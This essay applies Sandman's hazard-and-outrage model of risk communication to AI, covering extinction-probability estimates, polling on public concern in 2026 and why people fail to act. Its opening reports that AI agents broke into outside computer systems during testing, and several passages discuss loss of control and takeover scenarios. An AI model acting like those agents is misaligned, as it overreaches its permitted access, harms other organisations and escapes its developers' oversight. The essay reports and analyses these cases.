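In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing. Meta reported a similar case in August. Veiga notes that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The incidents are still good evidence that present-day agents sometimes do serious things nobody asked for, outside the places where their developers meant to confine them. Sceptics could once call that science fiction. None of the incidents left people permanently unable to stop the systems, so they are evidence for only one part of loss of control.

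The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped prepare, came out in early 2026, before the incidents. It found early signs of some of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and called the likelihood of that risk "unusually ambiguous".

People inside the industry have been blunter. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at 10%. Veiga reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that without more work on safeguards, a swarm of agents could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from other well-known figures, including 10–20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Many of these people gave no date,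 and they mean different things by "doom". They have also read one another's work for years, so ten of their estimates are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

Yampolskiy's reasons are more useful than his number. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his argument, he compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine. Keeping such a system safe for ever would mean writing the most complex software in history without bugs and keeping it that way for a century or more while the system rewrites itself. Nobody has done that with any complex program, and a failure that caused extinction would leave no chance to try again.

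Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, replies that people will build AI gradually and fix it as they go. He argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures, and that because advances spread quickly through the industry, no single system will get far enough ahead to dominate. Koçak and colleagues find that the two men agree about what AI can do today and that both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people will be able to recover from failures. Evidence could in principle settle both points, but if Yampolskiy is right about recovery, the decisive evidence would arrive too late to use.

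### The case that extinction talk is unfounded

The science writer Philip Ball attacked the whole debate in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026). He argues that the industry has imposed the story of an AI that destroys humanity on everyone else. In his account, journalists assume that the people who build the technology must know best, so they repeat a researcher's 10% without asking where it came from. Ball thinks people should challenge the framing rather than argue over the probability.

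He is right that nobody should accept an estimate because of who made it. Skill at training a model does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world. But the history fits his argument less well. Veiga points out that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, long before there was an AI industry to profit from the idea. And even if companies benefit from dramatic warnings, their motives do not make the hazard smaller.

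*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises a more technical objection. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the records of millions of similar houses. Extinction by AI has no such reference class, because past industrial revolutions and deadly accidents are too different from it. The essay concludes that the probability estimates are not justified well enough to guide policy. The review *Extinction of the human species* describes a similar difficulty for every possible cause of extinction, since all of them are very rare or unprecedented.

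This is a good reason to distrust any single figure, especially its decimal places, but it doesn't show that the probability is tiny. Much of the disagreement about hazard is over whether to multiply such uncertain probabilities by the magnitude of the harm, as Sandman's definition of hazard requires. Even the sceptics' 0.12%, if the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, comes to almost ten million expected deaths. On that arithmetic, nearly every probability people have given makes loss of control a high hazard. People who think the numbers are baseless will reply that a guess multiplied by eight billion is still a guess. They have a point, because the same method would make almost any imagined apocalypse look urgent. The calculation is only as good as the reasons for thinking that the probability isn't far smaller than 0.12%.

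There is much less dispute about smaller disasters. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave 70%. A communicator can therefore warn about a disaster of this size as something both groups expect.

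### Comparing AI with car crashes

Comparing a probability with a familiar danger makes it easier to grasp, but the result depends heavily on which expert one believes. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 20 years, and the risk is the same every year. If P is the total probability and n the number of years, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n), or 1 − 0.9^(1/20), which is about 0.53%. According to a figure widely quoted in 2016, an American's chance of dying in a car crash in a given year is 1 in 9,395, or about 0.011%. On these assumptions, AI would be about 50 times as likely as a car crash to kill an American in a given year.

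If the chance over 20 years is 0.1%, the yearly risk is 0.005%, about half the risk from cars. The two risks are equal when the 20-year chance is roughly 0.2%. The table uses the same method for the estimates above, counting about 24 years to 2050 and 75 to 2100. For the panel's catastrophe, the calculation assumes that exactly a tenth of people die, the minimum that would qualify.

| Estimate | One person's yearly risk of death | Compared with car crashes |
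|---|---|---|
| 10% over 20 years | 0.53% | About 50 times |
| 20% by 2100 (worried group) | 0.30% | 28 times |
| 5% by 2050 (panel, rapid progress) | 0.021% | Twice |
| 0.1% over 20 years | 0.005% | Half |
| 1% by 2050 (panel, slow progress) | 0.004% | Two fifths |
| 0.12% by 2100 (sceptical group) | 0.0016% | About a seventh |

The ranking reverses between the worried and the sceptical groups. It even reverses for the median expert on a single panel, depending on how fast AI improves.

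The comparison makes the AI figures look more reliable than they are by putting them beside the road figure, which comes from counting deaths. It also assumes a constant yearly risk for simplicity. If AI is dangerous because it is getting more capable, the risk is probably lower this year than it will be in ten years. The rows for existential catastrophe assume that everyone dies, although the term can include a future in which people survive but lose power.

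### How an assumption became an estimate

In 2016 the same comparison produced a small scandal. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, had needed to decide how much weight to give people not yet born. Its economists did not want to count future people for less merely because they would live later, but they allowed for the possibility that nobody would be alive to benefit. They assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year in their model, without trying to measure the actual risk.

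*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) said in its main text that the Stern Review had "suggested" an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, which was accurate but misleading. A full-page pull-quote in the report called the figure an "estimate" and added that, if it was correct, a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. Robinson Meyer built an article in The Atlantic around that line. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) traces what happened to the figure.

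Fortune was among the outlets that repeated the claim that the Stern Review put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century. The magazine also converted a lifetime car-crash risk of 1 in 120 into 1.2%, when the correct figure is about 0.8%.

A critic on Tumblr checked the Stern Review and found that the 0.1% figure was only an assumption. The researchers who had cited it admitted the mistake, published an erratum that linked to the critic, and got The Atlantic to correct its article. Sandman noticed a new mistake in the correction, which gave the assumption as a .01 chance instead of .001.

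Sandman thought the report's main point still held. People take precautions against car crashes even though a crash is unlikely, so they might do the same for unlikely catastrophes. That is fair, but the report made headlines because of the comparison, and nothing supported the comparison without the borrowed number. He also recalled an earlier case in which journalists reported the output of a US government flu model, 2 to 7.4 million deaths under certain assumptions, as an official prediction.

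Something similar happened on a smaller scale in July 2026, when Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* described the Delphi study as giving one-in-five odds of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions" within five years. A $100 billion loss in which nobody died could also meet the experts' definition of catastrophe.

### Why experts may keep quiet

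Silence about a risk is harder to notice afterwards than exaggeration. Experts have a reason to stay silent, since someone who correctly warns that a disaster has a 5% chance of happening will look wrong 19 times out of 20.

In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 people to find out whether the risk to their reputation puts people off warning others. In one, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years and could recommend a $10 billion vaccine programme. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. In another, people imagined warning of a storm that was either very unlikely (1%) but would kill 100 million people, or almost certain (99%) but would kill only one million. The expected death toll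 was nearly the same, but people were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income for anonymity when the storm was unlikely.

The researchers also asked 500 authors from leading machine-learning conferences to imagine warning about AI. These authors expected more criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe risk than of a likely but moderate one, even though the researchers had told them that both were equally important to prepare for. This expectation seems justified, since people in a further study, including judges and lawyers, thought a warning was less defensible if the disaster never came.

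These are modest differences in answers about imaginary situations, and they do not show how many real experts have stayed silent. But they suggest that a count of public warnings is a poor guide to what a field believes, and that anonymous surveys are better. Some bias may run the other way, because the most frightened experts have the strongest reason to speak. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* adds that AI safety advocates who rush to deny ever having raised a false alarm make matters worse, because they imply that even one would be shameful. Caviola and colleagues found that people blamed a warner less for a false alarm if the warner had said how unlikely the disaster was.

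### Stating an estimate

A communicator who has to put a figure on the hazard can take four steps.

1. Name the hazard. "AI risk" is too vague, and so is "catastrophe" unless it comes with a threshold, such as the number of deaths.
2. Give the period. A 10% chance by 2035 calls for a very different response from a 10% chance by 2100.
3. Give the range, including the low end, and say whether the figures are medians or means, whose they are, and what they assume. Trace each one to the people who produced it.
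4. Say who disputes it and why.

A warning about loss of control might read, "In a project that brought together people who disagree about AI, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at about one in 800. Both groups are judging something that has never happened, and some critics think nobody can put a meaningful number on it."

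## Measuring how upset the public is about AI

Sandman's model requires a communicator to estimate both the hazard and how upset the audience already is. The communicator assesses outrage by predicting it from the twelve outrage factors, then checking the prediction against what people say and do.

### Scoring three AI risks

The prediction must cover one risk and one audience, since people who live near a data centre see it differently from people 500 miles away. The assessor scores each factor according to how that audience sees the risk. A score of 0 means the risk falls at the end people find safe, 2 means it falls at the end that upsets them, and 1 means it falls in between or members of the audience would disagree. Writing down a reason for each score lets colleagues dispute it. Having a few members of the audience fill in a card themselves is even better.

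The table scores loss of control and job loss by how most American adults probably see them, and a data centre by how people living near it see it. All the scores are judgements. Sandman supplied the factors but not this scale, and another careful assessor would change several of the numbers.

| Outrage factor | Loss of control | Job loss | Data centre nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced | 2. A few companies take the risk on everyone's behalf. | 2. Employers decide whom to replace. | 2. The developer chooses the site. |
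| Industrial | 2. Companies build the systems. | 2. The cause is a commercial product. | 2. It is an industrial building. |
| Exotic | 1. People know chatbots, but not machines that escape control. | 0. Layoffs are an old story. | 1. It looks like a warehouse, but the hum is new to the area. |
| Memorable | 1. Films supply the pictures, since no real disaster has. | 1. Most people can picture a layoff, but not AI's part in it. | 1. No famous accident comes to mind, but neighbours see and hear it daily. |
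| Dreaded | 2. The worst case is extinction. | 1. Losing a job is frightening but survivable. | 1. Most complaints concern noise and bills, though some residents are afraid. |
| Catastrophic | 2. Everyone would suffer at once. | 0. Jobs tend to go a few at a time. | 0. The costs build up over years. |
| Unknowable | 2. Experts' estimates run from near zero to near certainty. | 1. Economists can count lost jobs but argue about the cause. | 0. Engineers can measure noise, water and electricity use. |
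| Controlled by others | 2. Ordinary people cannot switch the systems off. | 1. Workers can retrain, but cannot stop a layoff. | 2. The operator runs it day and night. |
| Unfair | 1. Companies collect the profits, but their owners would suffer too. | 2. Owners gain while workers lose. | 2. Neighbours bear the noise and most of the benefits go elsewhere. |
| Morally relevant | 1. Gambling with other people's lives is wrong, but nobody has died yet. | 1. Some people see a betrayal, others ordinary business. | 1. Some say the company is sacrificing the town, others that it is obeying the law. |
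| Untrustworthy sources | 2. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. | 2. The people who promise new jobs are selling the technology. | 2. The developer profits from playing down the costs. |
| Unresponsive process | 1. Companies have disclosed incidents, but the public has little say. | 1. Some workers can bargain through a union. | 1. Residents can speak at hearings, but officials may have made up their minds. |
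| Total out of 24 | 19 | 14 | 15 |

Loss of control scores well above the others, but nearly all of its lead comes from dread, catastrophe and control by others. Slovic found that people who rate a hazard high on one of these factors usually rate it high on the other two, so scoring them separately may count the same thing three times. Without these three factors, the totals are 13, 12 and 12. The totals also weight every factor equally, and there is no evidence for doing so.

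Even on that cautious reading, the model predicts at least as much outrage about machines escaping human control as about a noisy data centre next door. Warwick, a communication consultant, makes a similar prediction in *Public Perception of AI is a Signal*. She applies Sandman's formula and Slovic's two dimensions to AI, and expects dread and the unknown to drive how people see its risks. Yet the public anger easiest to find in 2026 is about data centres.

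Polls are the obvious way to measure how upset the public is about AI, but pollsters ask about different things. A person can agree that AI is dangerous without feeling worried, feel worried without ranking AI among the most important issues, or rank it highly and still do nothing about it.

### Agreeing that AI is dangerous

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all of them. He included only surveys that recruit people at random. Opt-in panels, which anyone can join, can give badly wrong results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. YouGov, a large polling company, also uses an opt-in panel, so its figures deserve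 somewhat more caution, even though it weights the answers to match the population.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good. In the same week, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and Democrats and Republicans hardly differed.

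People are most certain about AI's effect on jobs. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75%. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 37 countries that found pessimism about AI's effect on both jobs and inequality.

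All of these are opinions about the world, which people can hold calmly. A person's forecast of what AI will do doesn't show whether they have ever worried about it.

### Feeling worried

Questions about concern come closer to measuring what Sandman calls outrage. From 22 to 28 June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Roser reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. People who were more concerned outnumbered those who were more excited by more than five to one, compared with about two to one in 2021, when Pew worded the question slightly differently.

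In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of respondents, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, and 25% not so concerned or not concerned at all. Roser takes the combined 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival. That is a reasonable inference, but the wording makes concern easy to express. "Could" and "potentially" hedge the same claim twice, and few people would want to tell an interviewer that they don't care whether humanity survives.

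In an older question, YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In a 2023 poll of 20,810 adults, YouGov found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned, though more people were concerned about at least four other possible causes of extinction. By late 2024, the share had fallen to 36% of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*. That 36% and Quinnipiac's 73% do not show that fear doubled, because the questions are worded differently and Quinnipiac telephones people at random while YouGov surveys its panel online. The fall from 46% to 36% is more informative because the question stayed the same, and it happened while AI was improving.

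Concern was higher, at 49%, among people in the 2024 poll who said they knew a great deal about AI. But 72% of all respondents were not concerned that AI would cost them their own job or cut their hours. Respondents expected AI to be worse for society and the economy than for themselves. Gallup's 79% therefore does not measure how many workers fear for their own jobs.

Few pollsters ask people to name their feelings, but YouGov (2026) did. Between 31 March and 2 April, it asked 1,099 adults to choose any number of words from a list to describe how they felt about advances in AI. The most common choices were "cautious" (54%), "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%). Some of this counts as outrage in Sandman's sense, but it is much milder than the anger of residents who shout at public meetings.

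People also fear misuse of AI more than loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. This result fits poorly with the scorecard, which gives loss of control nearly the highest possible score. But using AI to design a plague is plainly wicked, so the moral factor would add to the outrage about misuse.

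### Ranking AI among the issues

AI looks much less important when people weigh it against other issues, and the result depends on whether the pollster mentions AI. From 8 to 12 October 2026, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote in the congressional midterms. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35% included AI, but people could choose many issues, and 85% included the economy.

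From 6 to 12 July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters an open-ended question about which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates discuss. Economic issues came first with 29%, followed by government ethics and reform with 9% and immigration with 7%. Pew listed every answer that reached 4%, and AI was not among them.

| Poll | Question | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
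| Pew Research Center, 6–12 July | The one issue voters most want candidates to discuss, in their own words | Under 4% | Economy, 29% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October, from EconoTimes | Extremely important to vote for Congress | 30%, for data centre construction | Situation in Iran, 47% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October, from EconoTimes | Among the most important issues in one's vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |

The open question is the better guide to what people have on their minds, because a list reminds them of AI. But the Pew survey preceded most of the summer's incidents and all of September's warnings, so the true figure may have been higher by November, though it can't have been very high. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), published on election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left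 roughly 30% for everything else, including health care and the war with Iran.

Congressional staff had expected this. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026), a spring survey of senior staff, found that 6% put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, and 93% included inflation. Staff can misjudge voters, but their guesses probably affect what members of Congress spend time on.

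Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to choose. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) poll of 9 to 13 October asked roughly 1,270 adults which party they trusted to handle AI better, and 26% said the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither. That 49% was the highest share for neither party on any of the poll's 13 issues, compared with 41% for corruption in government. A low ranking for AI as a voting issue may therefore understate how much people care about it.

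### Acting on it

The clearest public action on AI is opposition to data centres. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* shows residents at angry meetings in Minnesota, Virginia and New Jersey. One speaker tells officials to end a project, resign or face legal action, and the crowd cheers. Critics told PBS that the centres are loud, use energy and water, and lower the value of nearby homes. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* adds that many people link data centres to higher electricity bills and living costs, and that candidates have combined these complaints into a single case against the technology industry.

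Television crews go to the loudest meetings, so PBS's footage shows that the anger exists but not how common it is. Quinnipiac's telephone poll helps with that. It found that 72% would oppose an AI data centre in their community and 21% would support one. But telling a pollster you oppose something is much easier than attending a meeting, and most respondents presumably have no such project nearby.

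There is much less evidence that people act on their fear of losing control. Some make great personal sacrifices, as Coxon did by resigning from Anthropic, but they are insiders. Warwick mentions a growing number of people who refuse to use AI tools, some because of present harms and others because they fear what the technology may bring, but she gives no figures.

The model's prediction thus does badly on priorities and behaviour, where loss of control barely features, but better on policy. Slovic found that people want stricter regulation of hazards they dread, and Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Separately, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. People give up nothing by supporting a rule in a survey, which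 may be why the prediction succeeds on policy.

### What moved opinion in autumn 2026

September 2026 was an exceptional month for warnings about AI. After the summer's disclosures that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, two former Anthropic safety researchers said publicly that the industry was neglecting threats to human existence. Coxon's resignation post accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) describes what followed. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and on 12 September he published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance of extinction,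 but added that nobody really knew how to estimate it.

The 73% in Quinnipiac's press release cannot show a rise, because the release gives no earlier figure for that question. The release opens with the recent warnings about rogue agents and then gives the 73%, which encourages readers to assume that the warnings frightened the public.

Quinnipiac repeated its question about whether AI will do more harm or good in daily life. In March, 55% of 1,397 adults expected more harm and 34% more good. In late September, two weeks after Amodei's essay, the figures were 53% and 34%. The two-point change is well within sampling error. This is the most direct before-and-after comparison, and it shows no effect of the warnings. However, the test is not very sensitive, because a person could take Coxon entirely seriously and still expect a chatbot to be useful in daily life.

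A few days earlier, YouGov had reached a different conclusion in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September. The poll asked how serious AI's risks are, which is closer to what Coxon and Amodei had been discussing. 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Opinion about the dangers may well have changed in September while opinion about everyday life stayed the same. But the poll could not separate the effects of Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the summer's incidents, because they came so close together.

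Much of the decline in public opinion of AI came before the September warnings, so the warnings could not have caused it. Pew's ratio had already passed five to one in June. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported that concern was rising among the young, partly over jobs.

The warnings also met with suspicion. Samrat X and Sharma argue that AI may be dangerous even if the companies' leaders may be trying to fool the public. Many Americans would probably agree that the leaders may be doing so. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had little. Distrust is one of the outrage factors, so a warning from Amodei may make people angrier at the industry without making them more worried about losing control of its products. Veiga notes that the day after the essay appeared, President Trump played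 down the need for his administration to check AI development, though he accepted that some regulation was necessary.

Bills in Congress and protests are weak evidence of how the public feels. A bill shows what its sponsors want, or what they think will please voters, and a protest shows how strongly the people at it feel. Both can also raise public concern by giving reporters something to cover, but pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after to detect the effect. The midterms drew attention to AI, mostly through data centres, which PBS said could be a defining issue in some races. That may be true in a district with a large project, even though grocery prices and the state of democracy mattered to far more people in national polls.

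### Whether AI is a case of high hazard and low outrage

The answer differs for each of the dangers that people call AI risk, and for each audience.

Outrage is already high among people who live near a planned data centre. The usual hazards are noise, higher bills and heavy use of water and power. Engineers can measure these hazards, and they fall far short of a catastrophe. Sandman's model provides no basis for a campaign to make these residents more upset. But many of their complaints are about unfairness and coercion, so a low hazard doesn't make those complaints wrong.

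Job loss is nearer the middle of Sandman's map. Most Americans expect it, fewer seem to fear losing their own jobs, and economists disagree about how bad it will be. Ordinary dialogue seems appropriate for a typical worker. Young adults are becoming more worried, and anyone whose employer has announced cuts is likely to be upset already. If mass unemployment is coming, these two groups are right to worry and other workers are not worried enough.

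The case for precaution advocacy is strongest for misuse and large accidents. Expert forecasters and superforecasters both expect AI to cause a serious disaster by 2050. The public fears people who misuse AI more than it fears AI itself, but few voters treat any AI danger as a priority.

Loss of control is harder to classify because 73% of the public express concern, which is not apathy, but their outrage is weak and seldom affects what they do. Answers to Quinnipiac's poll suggest three audiences. The 25% who are not concerned fit Sandman's description of apathy. The 35% who are somewhat concerned already accept that AI could be dangerous, so they learn nothing new from a warning that only repeats this. Some of the 38% who are very concerned may be upset enough to need crisis communication, which would give them advice on what to do without alarming them further.

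This all assumes that the hazard is high. If the worried forecasters are right, a public that hardly ever mentions the subject unprompted is far too calm. Even the sceptical forecasters' much lower estimate might justify more attention. Someone who thinks the forecasts are baseless and the true risk is close to zero will take the same 73% as a sign of a frightened public that needs reassurance.

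## Finding out why people who hear about AI risk do not act

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, nearly three quarters of Americans said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, yet few of them do anything about it. Sandman thinks people who fail to act on a risk are often not apathetic, though someone who wants to warn the public may assume they are and look for a more frightening message. His *When People Are "Under-Reacting" to Risk* (2004), a short column for workplace safety specialists in The Synergist, lists eleven questions to ask about people who don't seem to take a danger seriously.

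### Eleven questions to ask in order

Sandman advises settling the early questions before the later ones. His examples come mostly from factories, but each question has a counterpart for AI.

1. Are they under-reacting at all? A voter who shrugs may be hiding real worry, or may be too frightened to think about the subject. The person giving the warning may also be wrong about the danger, as the sceptical forecasters believe.
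2. Can someone remove the danger at its source? Developers can confine AI agents more securely during tests, which would do more good than frightening people who have no say in the testing.
3. Are they ignorant? Some people haven't heard that AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. Sandman thinks his clients blame ignorance far too often, but sometimes they are right.
4. Are they misinformed? Someone may believe that an engineer can always switch an AI system off. The communicator should first grant that this is a reasonable thing to think about a machine, then explain why it might not hold for a system running on computers its developers don't control.
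5. Do they know how to protect themselves? Criminals can use AI to imitate a relative's voice. A family needs to agree on a password for emergencies and practise asking for it, because knowing about the fraud is not the same as having the skill to resist it.
6. Do they know that they know? A constituent may be perfectly able to write to a member of Congress but doubt that she could do it well, or that it would help. Sandman suggests offering several actions so that people can choose.
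7. Are they paying attention? A person can accept every word of a warning and forget it by dinner because the rent is due. Reminders help.
8. Do they have a reason not to pay attention? Sandman keeps a list of 16 reasons he has found among employees, including "my friends would laugh at me". A programmer whose salary depends on AI has at least one more.
9. Can the communicator make them more upset about the risk? Sandman recommends choosing three or four outrage factors to stress. For AI, the obvious candidates are control by others and distrust of the companies.
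10. Can the communicator make them angrier at whoever creates or tolerates the risk? Sandman says homeowners are likelier to test for radon once they have demanded that their children's school do so. Parents who insist that a school vet its AI tutor may go on to check the chatbot their child uses at home.
11. Can the communicator make them less upset about the precautions? Workers resent goggles, and an office worker may resent a rule that takes away a useful AI tool.

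Raising outrage comes ninth, so a campaigner who starts there has skipped eight other explanations. The second question matters more for AI than for most hazards. Sandman writes that risk communication is "a pallid (even an unethical) replacement" for a practical engineering fix where one exists, and that whoever caused the risk has the greatest duty to look for one. This is awkward for the head of an AI company who warns the public about the company's own products. He can reply that his competitors would carry on without him, so only public pressure for rules will make everyone safer. That is a fair point about the race between companies, but it doesn't excuse poor containment in his own tests.

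### Barriers to acting on extinction risks

In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, a 2016 email, Sandman asked why people do so little about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and an AI takeover. Such events ought to arouse a lot of outrage because they are catastrophic, exotic and memorable, but he names five barriers that work against this. People may find their fear unbearable and go into denial. They may think nothing can be done, feel that prevention isn't their responsibility, or consider the event too unlikely to bother with. They may also dislike the precautions more than the danger.

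Sandman's comparison with driving illustrates the sense of futility. Any driver can list ways to avoid a crash, but few people could say how to make an AI takeover less likely. Activists have suggestions, but people doubt that the measures would work, that governments would adopt them, or that one more supporter would make a difference. Some evidence for this barrier comes from the Cold War. The psychologist Susan Fiske's 1986 review of more than 50 studies, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, found that most Americans did nothing about the threat and thought they could do nothing. Antinuclear activists differed mainly in that they often thought about nuclear war and believed citizens could help prevent it. Most of the studies were surveys, so they can't show whether that belief led people into activism or grew out of it.

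Fiske adds that inaction is not irrational if people are right about how little influence they have. Encouragement alone is therefore a poor response to people who feel that acting is futile. A communicator also needs to offer actions that have some chance of working, and to be honest about how small one person's contribution may be.

Sandman observes that drivers accept responsibility for not crashing, whereas some extinction events would be nobody's fault and others everybody's, which he considers almost the same thing. AI fits this less well than climate change does, because a few companies build the most capable systems. But blaming those companies doesn't give anyone else a reason to act. The activists in Fiske's review blamed governments for the danger of nuclear war and still thought citizens had a duty to prevent it. A warning about AI can likewise ask people to help without accusing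 them of causing the problem.

Unlikelihood is a barrier to action. People exaggerate small chances, Sandman says, but when a catastrophe seems barely possible, they round its probability down to zero and think of the man on the pavement with a sign about the end of the world. He cites research by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for this pattern. His own guess is that it is easier to worry people about a pandemic that would kill millions than about one that would kill billions. If he is right, a warning about a large AI accident may persuade people who dismiss extinction as science fiction.

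Some people are torn between how awful a catastrophe would be and how unlikely it is. Sandman compares them to riders on a seesaw, who move to whichever side the speaker leaves empty. To worry them, he would concede how awful the event would be but stress how unlikely it is, so that they think to themselves that it would still be awful. He expects this to work only on ambivalent people, since someone with no opinion will probably accept what the speaker emphasises.

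His broader advice is to rely less on statistics and make people more outraged about the risk. He admits that this is slow, since conventional wisdom holds that it takes at least a generation to get people upset enough to act on a familiar risk, as it did with seat belts and smoke alarms. Anyone who shares Jacob Coxon's fear of extinction within ten years can't wait that long. It is quicker to attach a new danger to an existing fear, as when the Zika virus alarmed pregnant women who already worried about birth defects. A campaigner could start from people's worries about their jobs or children, but getting angry about layoffs doesn't teach anyone about losing control of AI.

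### When people dislike the precaution more than the danger

In the mid-1980s Sandman campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Many people agreed with him that the arms race might end in catastrophe, but they were more afraid that the Soviet Union would dominate a country that stopped competing. Anyone who expects China to take the lead during a pause in AI development will have the same objection to a pause. Others may fear overbearing regulators or not want to give up the medical advances they hope for. Describing loss of control more vividly does not answer any of these objections.

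Disliking a precaution can also affect what people believe about the danger. Sandman argues that people who enjoy their cars and air conditioning are motivated to decide that climate change isn't serious, while people who already disapproved of high consumption find it easy to believe that it is. He wrote in 2016 that the tantalising benefits of AI made people reluctant to consider that it might take over. This reluctance probably explains less of the public's inaction now that most Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, but it may still explain a good deal of the inaction among people who work in the industry.

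Campaigners are less convincing when they seem pleased about the remedy. In *Climate Change Risk Communication* (2009), a column about denial, Sandman points out that environmentalists wanted people to consume less before anyone worried about global warming, so audiences could suspect that the warming was an excuse. He was impressed when some environmentalists said they might accept nuclear power after all. By the same reasoning, a researcher who looks forward to the benefits of AI and regrets having to delay them should be a more convincing advocate of a pause than someone who has always hated technology companies. Sandman does not test this idea, but people plausibly trust advice more when the adviser stands to lose something by it.

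A communicator can find out which kind of objection someone has by asking whether they would want to prevent loss of control if doing so required no sacrifice. If they say yes, the conversation should be about the precaution. The choice of precaution makes a large difference, since far more Americans support safety standards than a halt to development. An objector may be right that a particular pause would do more harm than good, in which case the communicator should look for a better proposal.

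### Why apathy and denial call for opposite messages

An apathetic person has other things to worry about. Alarming information can help, at least briefly, by moving the risk up their list of worries. A person in denial already finds the subject unbearable, so Sandman expects the same information to make them avoid it more. They need help bearing the fear they already have. Both will say they just aren't interested, which makes them hard to tell apart.

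Sandman first worked this out for nuclear war. Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, toured the United States describing what a bomb would do if it exploded where her listeners were sitting. Activists called the speech a "bombing run", and thousands of them traced their involvement to it. But one evening a listener interrupted to say that the audience knew all that and wanted to know what they could do. In *Scared stiff*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1986, Sandman and JoAnn Valenti argued that most Americans had gone from apathetic to numb about nuclear war. They guessed that frightening speeches revived committed activists and startled apathetic people but made numb people more numb.

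They recommended four remedies: anger at those responsible, love for the people one wants to protect, hope, and action. Action can come first, because people look for reasons to justify what they have just done. Petitioners had noticed that people were more likely to read a leaflet after signing a petition than before. The advice was to start with an action that is easy, public and likely to feel effective.

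Anger can help people whose outrage about AI is supposedly too high, because that outrage is mostly fear and anger can make fear easier to bear. A communicator therefore has to know which emotion people feel, as well as how upset they are, to choose a message.

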